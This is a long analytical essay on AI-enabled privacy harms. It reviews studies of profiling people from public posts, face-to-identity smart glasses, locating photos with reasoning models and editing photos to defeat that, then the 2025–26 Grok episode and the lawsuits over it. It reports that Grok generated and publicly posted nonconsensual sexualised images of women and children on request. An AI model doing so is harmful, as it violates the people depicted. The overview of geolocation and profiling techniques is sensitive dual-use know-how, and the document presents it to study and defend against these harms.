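The work began with a student's complaint on Xiaohongshu (Rednote), a Chinese social platform. After the student did well in some competitions, the university's official account published articles with the student's name, course and photo, despite the student's objections. Few people read the articles at first, but anyone could find them later by searching for a name and a region. The complaint drew 2,159 comments, and the most prominent feeling in them was helplessness.

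Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people to find out which kinds of exposure people mind most. They described six situations in which one person investigates another, including dating, online gaming, a dispute-free exchange between neighbours and a check on a client, and asked how invasive it would be to learn facts of each tier. In all six, respondents rated aggregated facts the most invasive. The survey also asked whether it is an invasion of privacy for a stranger to systematically profile someone from public data. Answers spread across the whole scale, from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion".

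Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity could explain this. It holds that nobody can judge a flow of information without knowing who receives it and on what terms, and the general question leaves most of that out. A respondent who imagined a recruiter reading a list of publications and one who imagined a former partner looking for an address could give opposite answers without disagreeing. The six situations supplied the missing details, and the ratings then followed the same order each time. The theory also explains how someone can accept each lookup and still object to the profile. The university announced the prize to advertise itself, and reading about the prize fits that purpose, but a stranger combining it with the person's home town, daily routine and circle of friends does not.

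The split is weaker evidence for contextual integrity than Chen and colleagues think, because it would also appear if some respondents believed it is fine to use anything public, which the theory rejects. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to keep the facts fixed, vary the recipient and the purpose, and check whether the answers change with them.

The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents rated all three tiers for each situation, which encourages them to rank the tiers. They came from academic mailing lists and networks, and most were men who knew language models well. The published gender shares (69.1%, 29.1% and 1.8%) are possible with 55 respondents but not with 60, so some answers may be missing.

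### Clues spread over many posts

Chen and colleagues counted facts, which gives someone's city the same weight as their street. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) devised a score that distinguishes the two and tested it on social media accounts of fictional people.

Researchers first studied how 318 real accounts on Rednote and Instagram reveal personal information, then used a language model to invent 50 users, each with a hidden profile of 28 attributes. The model planned which attributes each user would leak and wrote ten ordinary posts per user containing the clues. Together with 1,569 images, the posts leaked 781 attributes, about 16 per user. The users stated only 8.0% of these outright. An observer could infer another 28.6% from a single post, and the remaining 63.4% only by combining posts.

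The 63.4% figure describes the plan the researchers gave the model, and they say the benchmark does not estimate how common such leaks are on real platforms. The figure may not describe the benchmark accurately either, because a separate difficulty label puts only 50.7% of the attributes in the class that requires two or more posts, and the paper does not explain the gap. Sixteen leaks in ten posts is probably far more than a normal account would have, since most of its posts may contain no clue.

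The score, which they call the *Privacy Exposure Score* (PES), is a weighted average over the attributes that a user's posts leak:

PES = Σ gⱼsⱼ / Σ sⱼ

For each attribute j, gⱼ measures how precisely the attacker has determined it, from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for the exact value. The weight sⱼ, from 1 to 5, reflects how sensitive the attribute is for that person. Occupation gets a low weight for a teacher and the highest for an undercover police officer.

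Suppose the nurse's posts leak her job, with a sensitivity of 1, and her home address, with a sensitivity of 4. Peng and colleagues divide an address into province, city and street, and a job into industry, role and specific position. They do not publish the value of each step, so this example uses equal steps of one third.

| | Job found | Address found | Attributes matched | PES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
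| Attacker A | Exact position (g = 1) | Province only (g = 1/3) | 2 of 2 | (1 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) / 5 = 0.47 |
| Attacker B | Health care only (g = 1/3) | Street (g = 1) | 2 of 2 | (1/3 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 0.87 |

Both attackers would get full marks on accuracy alone, but attacker B gets a much higher exposure score. That seems right, since B could turn up at the target's home.

The score has three limitations. It divides by the total sensitivity of what leaked, so someone with one leaked fact and someone with sixteen can both score 1. It therefore measures how well the attacker did but is a poor guide to how exposed one person is compared with another. It does not count false claims about anything the posts did not leak. It also adds attributes up one at a time, although an address and a daily routine together are more useful to a burglar than the sum of the two.

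Peng and colleagues used the score to compare several methods. A model that read only the text of the posts scored 0.22. An agent that could also examine the images and use search and maps scored 0.44, and their own system, Argus, scored 0.55. Argus's lead was largest on facts that required several posts, where it scored 0.56 against 0.39.

Argus does better on these because it keeps uncertain guesses and revisits them when it finds more evidence. In one case, a photo showed the name of a housing complex, but complexes in several cities share that name. A later photo showed a notice about maintenance fees that named a district. Argus went back to the first clue, identified the city, and concluded that the user lived in the complex rather than just visiting. The simpler agent had both clues but did not connect them. When the researchers removed the part of Argus that stores and connects evidence,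 its score on facts of this kind dropped from 0.56 to 0.38.

In a test without the step that checks evidence before accepting a guess, Argus matched slightly more attributes, 74% against 71%, but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50 because its answers were vaguer or concerned less sensitive matters. A language model scored all the results. Human reviewers agreed with more than 90% of its decisions in a sample, and the main methods ranked in the same order under the human scores.

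### Starting from a face

Chen and colleagues' agent requires a name, and Peng and colleagues' system requires an account. Someone who sees a stranger on a train has neither, but can take a photo and use a face-search engine to find public web pages that show the same face.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that used a language model to read web pages about a person. It worked with a pair of Meta's camera glasses, which look almost like ordinary ones, and went automatically from a face to a name, a phone number and a home address, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. Henkel and Kremer (2024), in *The Harvard Crimson*, describe a video in which Ardayfio greets a woman by name at a station and suggests they met through a local foundation. She smiles, agrees and gets up from her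 seat, although they have never met.

One filmed success does not show how often the system fails, and a false match at the first step would attach a whole profile to the wrong person. But the video does show that an accurate name and foundation were enough to make the invented meeting believable. People in a station expect strangers to see their faces, but not to know their names and where they volunteer. In terms of contextual integrity, the system therefore breaks the norms of the setting even if every page it reads is public.

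Nguyen and Ardayfio called I-XRAY a public awareness campaign. According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they did not release it but wrote a guide to how people can remove themselves from the databases it relied on.

404 Media noted at the time that large technology companies had refused to release anything similar because of the danger. In June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put code for such a feature, internally called NameTag, into the phone app for its smart glasses. Horne (2026) summarised the findings in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The feature did not appear to be switched on, but WIRED dated its core parts to as early as January. Meta said that it was still only exploring the technology. Miller (2026), in *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported the removal on 8 June. Constantin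 (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's discovery and that 50 million phones had the software.

Meta's decision affects only its own feature. In *I-XRAY*, their account of the project, Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024) say that any hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked just as well as the glasses.

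## Finding where an ordinary photo was taken

I-XRAY needed a face, but a photo with nobody in it can still reveal where someone lives. Phones often save GPS coordinates in the image file. Many platforms now delete them when a user uploads a photo, but the street in the background remains visible. Yan, Cheng and colleagues point out in *GeoEdit* (2026) that working out a location from the background alone used to take a trained analyst. A very determined amateur could also do it. In a case reported in 2019, a man used a Japanese pop singer's selfies to find her home and then assaulted her (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026).

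### How a model narrows down a place

A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can now do much of the analyst's work. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, built a system called GeoTrace to study how. The model lists all the clues to location in the picture, such as plants, climate, building styles, road markings and lettering, before guessing a place. It next chooses a country, then a state or province, city, neighbourhood and street, with each choice limiting the next, and checks its choices against the web. If the evidence runs out, the model is supposed to stop at a less precise answer.

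One example is a view over a shopping street. The model identified two shop signs, a third sign faintly visible in the distance, red kerbs and flats above the shops. It inferred the United States from the architecture and road markings, then used the combination of shops to infer Texas and finally a single development in north Austin that has all three. Each of these shops could be in many towns, but few places have all of them. Sweeney's census work relied on the same effect with birth dates, sex and ZIP codes. Picking out one circle with a radius of a kilometre from the Earth's roughly 148 million square kilometres of land takes about 25.5 bits of information, slightly less than it took to single out one American in 1990.

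Shi and colleagues examined the explanations the model gave for its correct answers. When its guess was within 200 km, it mostly cited the type of environment, plants and climate. When its guess was within 1 km, it cited signs in 69% of cases and small street fittings in 66%. This does not prove that the signs made the guesses more accurate, because the analysis left out the wrong answers, and the model may have cited signs just as often in those.

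Experiments that alter a photo are better evidence of which details reveal its location. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a photo that included a church with a stainless-steel cross, and it identified the church, which is in Suzhou, China. When they covered the cross, o3 could name only the city. When they covered the main clue in a photo of Cleveland, Ohio, o3 still found the exact place from the waterfront and railway tracks. Hiding one distinctive detail can therefore prevent a model from finding the exact place, but some photos contain other details that are enough to identify it.

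### How often the models are right

Luo and colleagues took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, posing for more than 100 of the scenes themselves. The photos include selfies, houses, and reflections in car bodies and glass. For comparison, 268 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, guessed the locations. All were non-experts, which the paper defines as people with less than six months' experience of locating photos. The table gives results for the first guess.

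| Guesser | Gave a usable address | Within 1,850 feet | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 16% | 4.9% | 3.4 km |

The seven reasoning models located an average of 11.6% of photos to within 1,850 feet, about twice the human rate. The average was 14.6% without two Claude models that rarely gave an address, sometimes because they declined to. The study shows that models can beat untrained people, but it did not test the trained analysts whose work the models might replace.

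The human guessers and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ more in their typical errors than in their success rates. Luo and colleagues estimate the area left to search as π times the median error times the mean error. This gives about 16,400 square kilometres for the human guessers and about 215 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 76 times less. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the model gave no usable address for 15% of the photos and those may have been the hardest.

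The 1,850-foot (564-metre) threshold comes from California's privacy law, which treats device data that can place a person within that radius as precise geolocation, a kind of sensitive personal information. Luo and colleagues treat correct guesses as evidence that a model could enable violations of the law. But by their own account the definition covers data from a device, so a guess based on a hedge and a street sign may fall outside it. They also acknowledge that the threshold applies only in California.

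A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which in a city may contain thousands of homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was in the right census block, roughly the right street, for only 32 photos. The models did best on pictures of people in public places and worse on pictures of homes, which matters because a home address is usually the most dangerous thing to reveal. They did worst on reflections, with 3.5% within the legal distance.

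Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that stated the location directly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4%. They report a cost of about 17 cents a photo with Gemini, although their total of $95.38 for 525 photos works out to about 18 cents each.

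The 25.7% cannot be compared directly with the Californian results, since a circle with a radius of 1 km covers more than three times the area of the legal one. The mean error was 521 km against a median of 9 km, so a minority of guesses were very far off. Some successes may also come from memorisation, because 319 of the 525 photos came from two older public collections that the models may have seen in training. The 46 photos that members of the research group took would be a cleaner test.

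On the other hand, both models are cheap, and their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 mini placed only 7.6% of the photos within 1 km when Shi and colleagues simply asked it where each one was, compared with 17.0% in GeoTrace. Luo and colleagues also tested o3 on 50 Google Street View images from across the United States, and it placed 16% within the legal distance without tools such as web search and 34% with them. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

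### From one photo to an album

Few people post only one photo. If a model has a chance p of placing any one photo within 1 km, and the photos are independent of each other, the chance that it places at least one of n photos that closely is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 25.7%, this gives 59% for three photos and 95% for ten.

The calculation is only an illustration, because photos in one album are not independent. Somebody who lives among distinctive shopfronts will post many easy photos, and somebody who lives beside identical fields will post many hard ones. Suppose that half of all albums contain photos with a 45% chance each and the other half photos with a 6.4% chance. The average is still 25.7%, but the results for several photos change:

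| Photos in the album | All photos equally likely to succeed | Half the albums easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 51% |
| 10 | 95% | 74% |

In the extreme case, where ten photos show the same view, the chance stays at 26%.

The observer also does not know which guesses are right. If 25.7% of guesses are good, ten photos produce between two and three good guesses on average and seven or eight bad ones. If the owner took the photos in one area, the good guesses will cluster while many of the bad ones scatter, so an observer can often tell them apart. This does not work for a holiday album, and a correct guess about a beach does not reveal where the owner lives. Captions and other posts can supply details missing from the pictures, as they did for Argus with the housing complex.

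Wang and colleagues tested this directly with 50 sets of three photos from nearby places. They had a model locate each photo and another model combine the three answers into one. The combined answer was within 1 km about a third of the time, while GPT-5 managed this for about a fifth of single photos. At that rate, the formula predicts that at least one of three guesses would be right about half the time, so combining the answers achieved only part of the theoretical gain. It is unclear how close together the photos were, because the paper gives the radius as 25 metres in one place and 25 km in another.

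### Editing the photo first

Hiding the detail that gives a place away before posting a photo is less effective than it sounds. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) took 172 of the Californian photos and covered the most telling detail in each with a white patch. The share for which o3 named the right city fell only from 28.6% to 25.4%. In one example, the model recognised a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, from a group of luxury shops. Removing the main shopfront did not change its answer, but adding a plausible plaque with a misleading name instead changed it to Coral Gables, Florida.

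Luo and colleagues had more success with blurring, which cut the average rate of guesses within the legal distance from 37% to 11% in a small test on three models. They blurred the photos by hand and may have hidden more than one clue in each, whereas Xu and colleagues covered a single detail.

Shi and colleagues replaced the clues in photos with false ones. Their defence, GeoShift, picks a distant place with the same climate, terrain and density as the scene, then changes about three details to match that place. It may also add a watermark too faint to notice. In a photo of a ship in San Diego, it changed "Berkeley" to "Sydney" and the American flag to an Australian one, and the model answered Sydney. Across all 525 photos, the share that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and its median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. GeoShift used Gemini 3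 Flash to plan the edits, but it also worked against GPT-5 mini, cutting that model's share from 17.0% to 2.5%. Removing the clues without replacing them left GPT-5 mini at 10.9%.

Xu and colleagues' system works in a similar way. It makes three versions of a photo, one with the top clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a false clue added, and keeps whichever moves o3's guess furthest. The researchers then showed the chosen version to seven models not used in the editing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) published a different system, also called *GeoCloak*, which combines edits with subtle changes to the pixels.

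| Study | Model guessing | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Within 25 km | 58.5% | 12.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right street or block | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right city | 44.6% | 11.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Five models, several methods | Right city | 41.2% | 9.9% |

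The rows use different photos and measures, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In every row, between a seventh and a quarter of the successful guesses remain after editing. If each edited photo has a 3.8% chance of being placed within 1 km, the simple formula gives a 32% chance that at least one photo in an album of ten will be. Editing hides the country much less well than the street. GPT-5 still named the right country for 83% of Xu and colleagues' edited photos.

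The main alternative is to alter pixels across the whole image in a way that confuses models. One such method protected photos about as well as Xu and colleagues' edits, with o3 naming the right city 7.5% of the time, against 9.4% with the edits. But twenty volunteers judged only 2.4% of the photos with altered pixels natural, compared with 85.4% of the edited photos and 98.1% of the originals. Yan and colleagues add that ordinary compression and resizing easily undo such changes, which tend to work only on particular models. Wang and colleagues' newer version survived compression, and human raters thought it looked natural. A tool designed to strip out such changes still reduced the average error this version caused in GPT-5's guesses from 194 km to 50 km.

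### What editing costs

An edited photo is partly false, so friends who see the ship will read the wrong name and port, as will anyone who later relies on the photo as a record, such as an insurer or a court. The owner has consented to the change, but her viewers do not know about it. Yan and colleagues call their design "trap-like" because the picture looks normal but misleads anyone who tries to locate it. Editing works best for photos whose location does not matter to the people meant to see them. Wu and colleagues left out photos dominated by a famous landmark, reasoning that someone who fills the frame with the Eiffel Tower probably wants people to know she is in Paris.

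Hiding where a photo was taken may also require disclosing the location. Wu and colleagues' system needs the true location to check whether a model can still find it, and it sends the photo and location to the company that runs the model. Users can run the process on their own machines instead, but local models may protect less well. When an open-weight model planned the edits in Shi and colleagues' system, 9.3% of photos could still be located to within 1 km, compared with 3.8% with a closed model, and the pictures changed more. The editing itself is cheap. Shi and colleagues' system costs about 6 cents and takes 36 seconds per photo, while the medians for Wu and colleagues' system at its strongest setting are 32 cents and more than eight minutes.

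Editing a photo does not protect its owner if the original is already public. The tests assume that the attacker sees only the edited version, but a friend may have reposted the original, and comparing the two would show which details the owner considered revealing. Someone else's photo of the same street may also still be online. Shi and colleagues warn that if the software makes each picture look as if it was taken in a different city, an observer can spot the contradictions and ignore the edits. They suggest choosing one false place for all the photos from a given location, but that would require the owner to treat years of posts as a set.

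Later models may also get past today's edits. In 65% of the cases where Shi and colleagues' defence failed, the model had detected clues that conflicted with the rest and discarded them. When they told Gemini 3 Flash to look for such conflicts, its median error fell from 1,156 km to 749 km, which is still too large to help a stalker. Wu and colleagues found that a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the right city for 13.8% of edited photos, compared with 9.9% across all their tests. It had also done better on the originals (51.3%), so the defence cut its success by about the same proportion. This is a hopeful sign for the near future, but the edits in a published photo are fixed, and an observer can try again with each new model.

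### Good reasons to locate a photo

Many people have good reasons to find out where a photo was taken. Journalists and human rights investigators compare the roads and buildings in a video of an attack with satellite images to check whether it shows the town named in the caption. Rescuers may have only a lost walker's last photo to guide their search. Wang and colleagues mention faster disaster response as a benefit of the technology. A family may want to know where a grandparent stood in an old photo.

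For this kind of work, a model's guess is useful even if it is often wrong, because an investigator can check it against a map before acting. A stalker can also check a guess by visiting the place. Nothing in the photo distinguishes the two uses. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the difference would depend on who receives the location and on what terms. A reporter who establishes that a shell hit a particular market serves a purpose that the person filming probably shares, but publishing the exact window she filmed from can put her in danger.

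Editing photos makes it harder to verify where they were taken. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use editing to manipulate what a picture appears to show. For a few cents, a propagandist could make a photo of a bombed street look as if it was taken in another city by changing the signs, which are among the first things an investigator would check.

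## Turning clothed photos into sexual images: Grok in 2025 and 2026

The image models that can swap a shop sign to protect a photo's owner can also replace the clothes of the person in it. Around New Year 2026, large numbers of users on the social platform X asked the chatbot Grok to undress women in photos that the women had posted themselves. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that developed Grok. xAI later merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and was renamed SpaceXAI, then SpaceX Super Intelligence.

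### From a new feature to a worldwide scandal

By May 2025, Grok would publicly undress women in photos on X, according to a 404 Media report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. In August xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. Updates to Google's and OpenAI's image tools in 2025 also let users strip people down to swimwear, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

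On 29 December X gave its users a feature for altering real photos, The Independent reported. Anyone could reply to a woman's post and ask Grok to change her photo, and Grok's public account would post the result in the same thread, where she and her followers would see it. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

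The first response came on Grok's own account, which announced "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026). That account mostly publishes the chatbot's automatic replies, so the post is weak evidence of what the company's staff thought. Musk first reacted by laughing at the images and praising X's growth in users, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). He also wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, according to Sherwood News. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse material, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

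On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, the company announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the app and website kept making sexual content in private.

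By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans on Grok, and France, the UK, India, Australia and Brazil were among the countries that had opened investigations. California's attorney general opened one too and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* describes the source photos as "ordinary images of women and children available on the internet". The Illinois Attorney General and 34 counterparts in other US states and territories also wrote to the company. They asked how it would stop Grok from making these sexual images and delete the existing ones, and they wanted X users to be able to decide whether Grok may edit their photos.

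### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues took Grok's total output from a firm that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and scaled up the result. An earlier, smaller study by the European non-profit AI Forensics, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covers the week in which the surge began.

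| Study | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexual images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

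Most of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million probably comes from what each group counted. The Center included men and children and treated underwear and swimwear as sexual, while the Times journalists counted only women and called their figure conservative. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, so about 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81) showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the 41% in the Times.

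Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found a far lower rate. It saw roughly one nonconsensual sexual image a minute on 31 December, or about 60 an hour, while the Center's total works out to more than 11,000 an hour. Copyleaks looked at the first day of the surge, covered only the part of the image stream it could observe, and tried to count only images made without consent.

The two largest studies don't show how many images lacked consent. The Center did not look at the original photos or the requests, so it could not determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the three million may show invented people, or users who altered their own pictures. Better evidence comes from a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin who read about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real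 women or minors, The Guardian reported. That share describes requests in one small sample, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the millions of images. None of the studies counted the people in the images, and one photo can yield many images.

The figures for children are the least certain. The Center found 101 sexual images of children in its sample and estimated more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age by appearance adds an unmeasured error. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics relied on Google's Gemini model to judge the ages. The 2% figure is compatible with the Center's 0.5% because it includes 18-year-olds and is not limited to sexual images.

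One of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. By the lowest estimate from the Times, Grok posted more than forty times as many images in nine days. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still image.

### Why one clothed photo is enough

An image editor of this kind learns from a very large number of captioned pictures. It learns which shapes, colours and textures tend to occur together, for example how light falls across a shoulder. When a user supplies a photo and an instruction, the model keeps whatever the instruction doesn't cover, usually the face, pose and background, and generates the rest to fit both the instruction and the parts it keeps.

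The model takes the person's build, skin tone and lighting from the photo, but the photo doesn't show what the clothes cover. The model fills that in with something typical of the bodies in its training pictures, which belong to other people, and a second attempt would produce a different body. The generated image therefore reveals nothing true about the person beyond what the original photo showed.

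This is why fabrication takes so little material. The attacks on Reddit accounts had to identify the real author of a set of comments, and they did much better on people who had written more. A fabricated image doesn't have to match the woman's real body, so more photos of her would add little. One clear picture of her face is enough to tie the image to her, and the rest comes from pictures of strangers. The hypothetical nurse's holiday photo would be enough, and so would a hospital staff-page photo that she never chose to publish.

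The January images harmed women even when viewers knew they were fake, so a clear label or a quick denial would not have removed the harm. Users asked for the images in public, under the woman's own post, and Grok's account published them in reply, so anyone who followed the thread could see that Grok had made them. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under an image of herself, objecting to what strangers had done with her likeness in front of an audience. In Solove's list of privacy harms, this is closer to appropriation than to distortion, since nobody in the thread was misled. If the image reaches an employer or a classmate who doesn't know its origin, she suffers the harm of distortion as well.

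*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous message board, found 16,876 requests for sexual images of particular people, about a fifth of all the posts it examined. Three-quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities. The researchers could match replies to only 22.6% of the requests, though the true rate may be somewhat higher because the matching software could miss replies. Many requests went unanswered because a volunteer had to make each image. The shortage of volunteers gave ordinary people protection much like practical obscurity, and Grok removed it by answering automatically, for free and in seconds.

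### User or toolmaker: the lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits depend on whether responsibility for an image lies with the person who requests it or the company whose system makes it. xAI has consistently held users responsible. In January a spokesperson for X said that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reported that the company told Bloomberg that users, not xAI, had generated the images at issue in three cases about childhood photos. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported that in July xAI sued a man who, it alleges, used Grok to make sexual images of adults and children.

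In November the company added that these "bad actors" had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it had promptly tightened them. Users did trade methods for getting past Grok's limits, but in early January plain requests in public threads were enough.

How much the company did also depends on where the user made the image.

| Where the user asks | Who makes the image | Who publishes it | Plaintiffs who describe this |
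|---|---|---|---|
| In a thread on X | Grok, on the company's computers | Grok's account | Amani Al-Khatahtbeh |
| In Grok's app | Grok, on the company's computers | The user, if anyone | Two women in Wyoming and Wisconsin |
| In another firm's app, built on a downloadable model | The app, with a model that someone else developed | The user, if anyone | Three teenagers in Tennessee |

The argument that the user is the sole author of an image is weakest when Grok posts the image itself. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) sets out her allegations, which no court has tested. She had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and a hijab. Several accounts replied with requests to sexualise it, and by her account Grok posted the results, including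 some without the hijab. She alleges that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and was an attack on her religious identity.

Her claim about the hijab tests the idea of fabrication harm, because hair is not a private part of the body in most settings. The hair in the picture was invented, so the image revealed nothing, and a viewer who does not wear a hijab might see an ordinary portrait. Contextual integrity helps explain the harm, because she had set the terms on which strangers see her and the image broke them in front of the people she was addressing. Other toolmakers also seem to treat this edit as ordinary. In a Guardian test of several chatbots reported on 1 October, ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated woman when asked, and Gemini did so after the testers reworded the request, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab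 in Guardian Tests* (2026). Because the woman was not real, the result may not fully apply to photos of actual people.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has made the most direct legal argument that xAI itself creates Grok's images. She sued the company in January over images of her, including one she says was made from a photo of her fully clothed at 14. Companies usually defend such cases with Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers argue that it does not apply because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", The Verge reported. xAI sued her in Texas the same week. If courts accept her argument, it would also help Al-Khatahtbeh.

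The second row covers cases in which the company made the images but did not publish them. In July, two women joined a class action alleging that men they or their families knew had used Grok to make sexual images from photos of them as children. One woman's stepfather allegedly made some 7,000 explicit images and videos from a photo of her at about age 11 and traded them online. The other woman's photo came from a school graduation. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of obstructing the investigation into the stepfather. They allege that its one report to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation left out the abusive images and the internet address that would have helped police find him. According to Dupré, the clearinghouse has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports lack the information investigators need. The clearinghouse has also written that many companies send reports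 with little information and that the law did not require more.

The three teenagers in Tennessee filed the class action in March against xAI alone. The source images allegedly included high school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them. In July they added Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, alleging that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on its tools. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control. The developer usually cannot see what users ask for, so a claim against it has to rest on how it designed and released the model. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that Stability AI dropped strong safety restrictions because they made a version unpopular. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says that it has robust safeguards.

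On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia brought the first suits by US states over the issue, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. Both suits rely on consumer protection law and almost completely avoid the question of who made the images. Virginia's central claim is that the companies misled the public about their safeguards, which it can prove without showing who made any particular image. Virginia also alleges that the companies left out safeguards to attract users, and that limiting Grok to paying customers in January "simply made that generation profitable". It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus the profits.

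Virginia's case has two weak points. First, the state alleges that most major developers designed their products to prevent anyone from making sexual images (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*), but in 2025 Google's and OpenAI's tools would also alter photos of clothed people to show them in swimwear. Second, the suit is a consumer claim, so it protects only consumers. The Attorney General of Virginia (2026) described it as justice for Virginians with X accounts who believed the company's assurances, but a woman without an account, whose photo a colleague took from a staff page, was never misled by those assurances.

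GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law* reports a similar suit by the city of Baltimore, and Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a separate class action from January. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that a survivor of child abuse sued xAI in August, alleging that Grok produced new material from decades-old images of her. She also alleges that xAI trained Grok on those images, which would mean that the bodies in a model's training data are not always those of anonymous strangers.

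### Laws against the images and the apps

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law from May 2025, focuses on publication. It makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, including AI forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photo. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor.

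The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' material to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has been able to enforce this requirement since May 2026, a year after the Act became law.

The criminal part of the Act was already in force when the flood of images began, but it did little to stop it. One reason is that the Act defines an intimate image, roughly, as one that shows nudity or sexual conduct. That excludes many of the January pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and any portrait edited only to remove a hijab. Another reason is that the crime requires a person who knowingly publishes the image. On X, a user requested the image and an automated account published it, so prosecutors would have to decide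 which of them, if either, meets that requirement.

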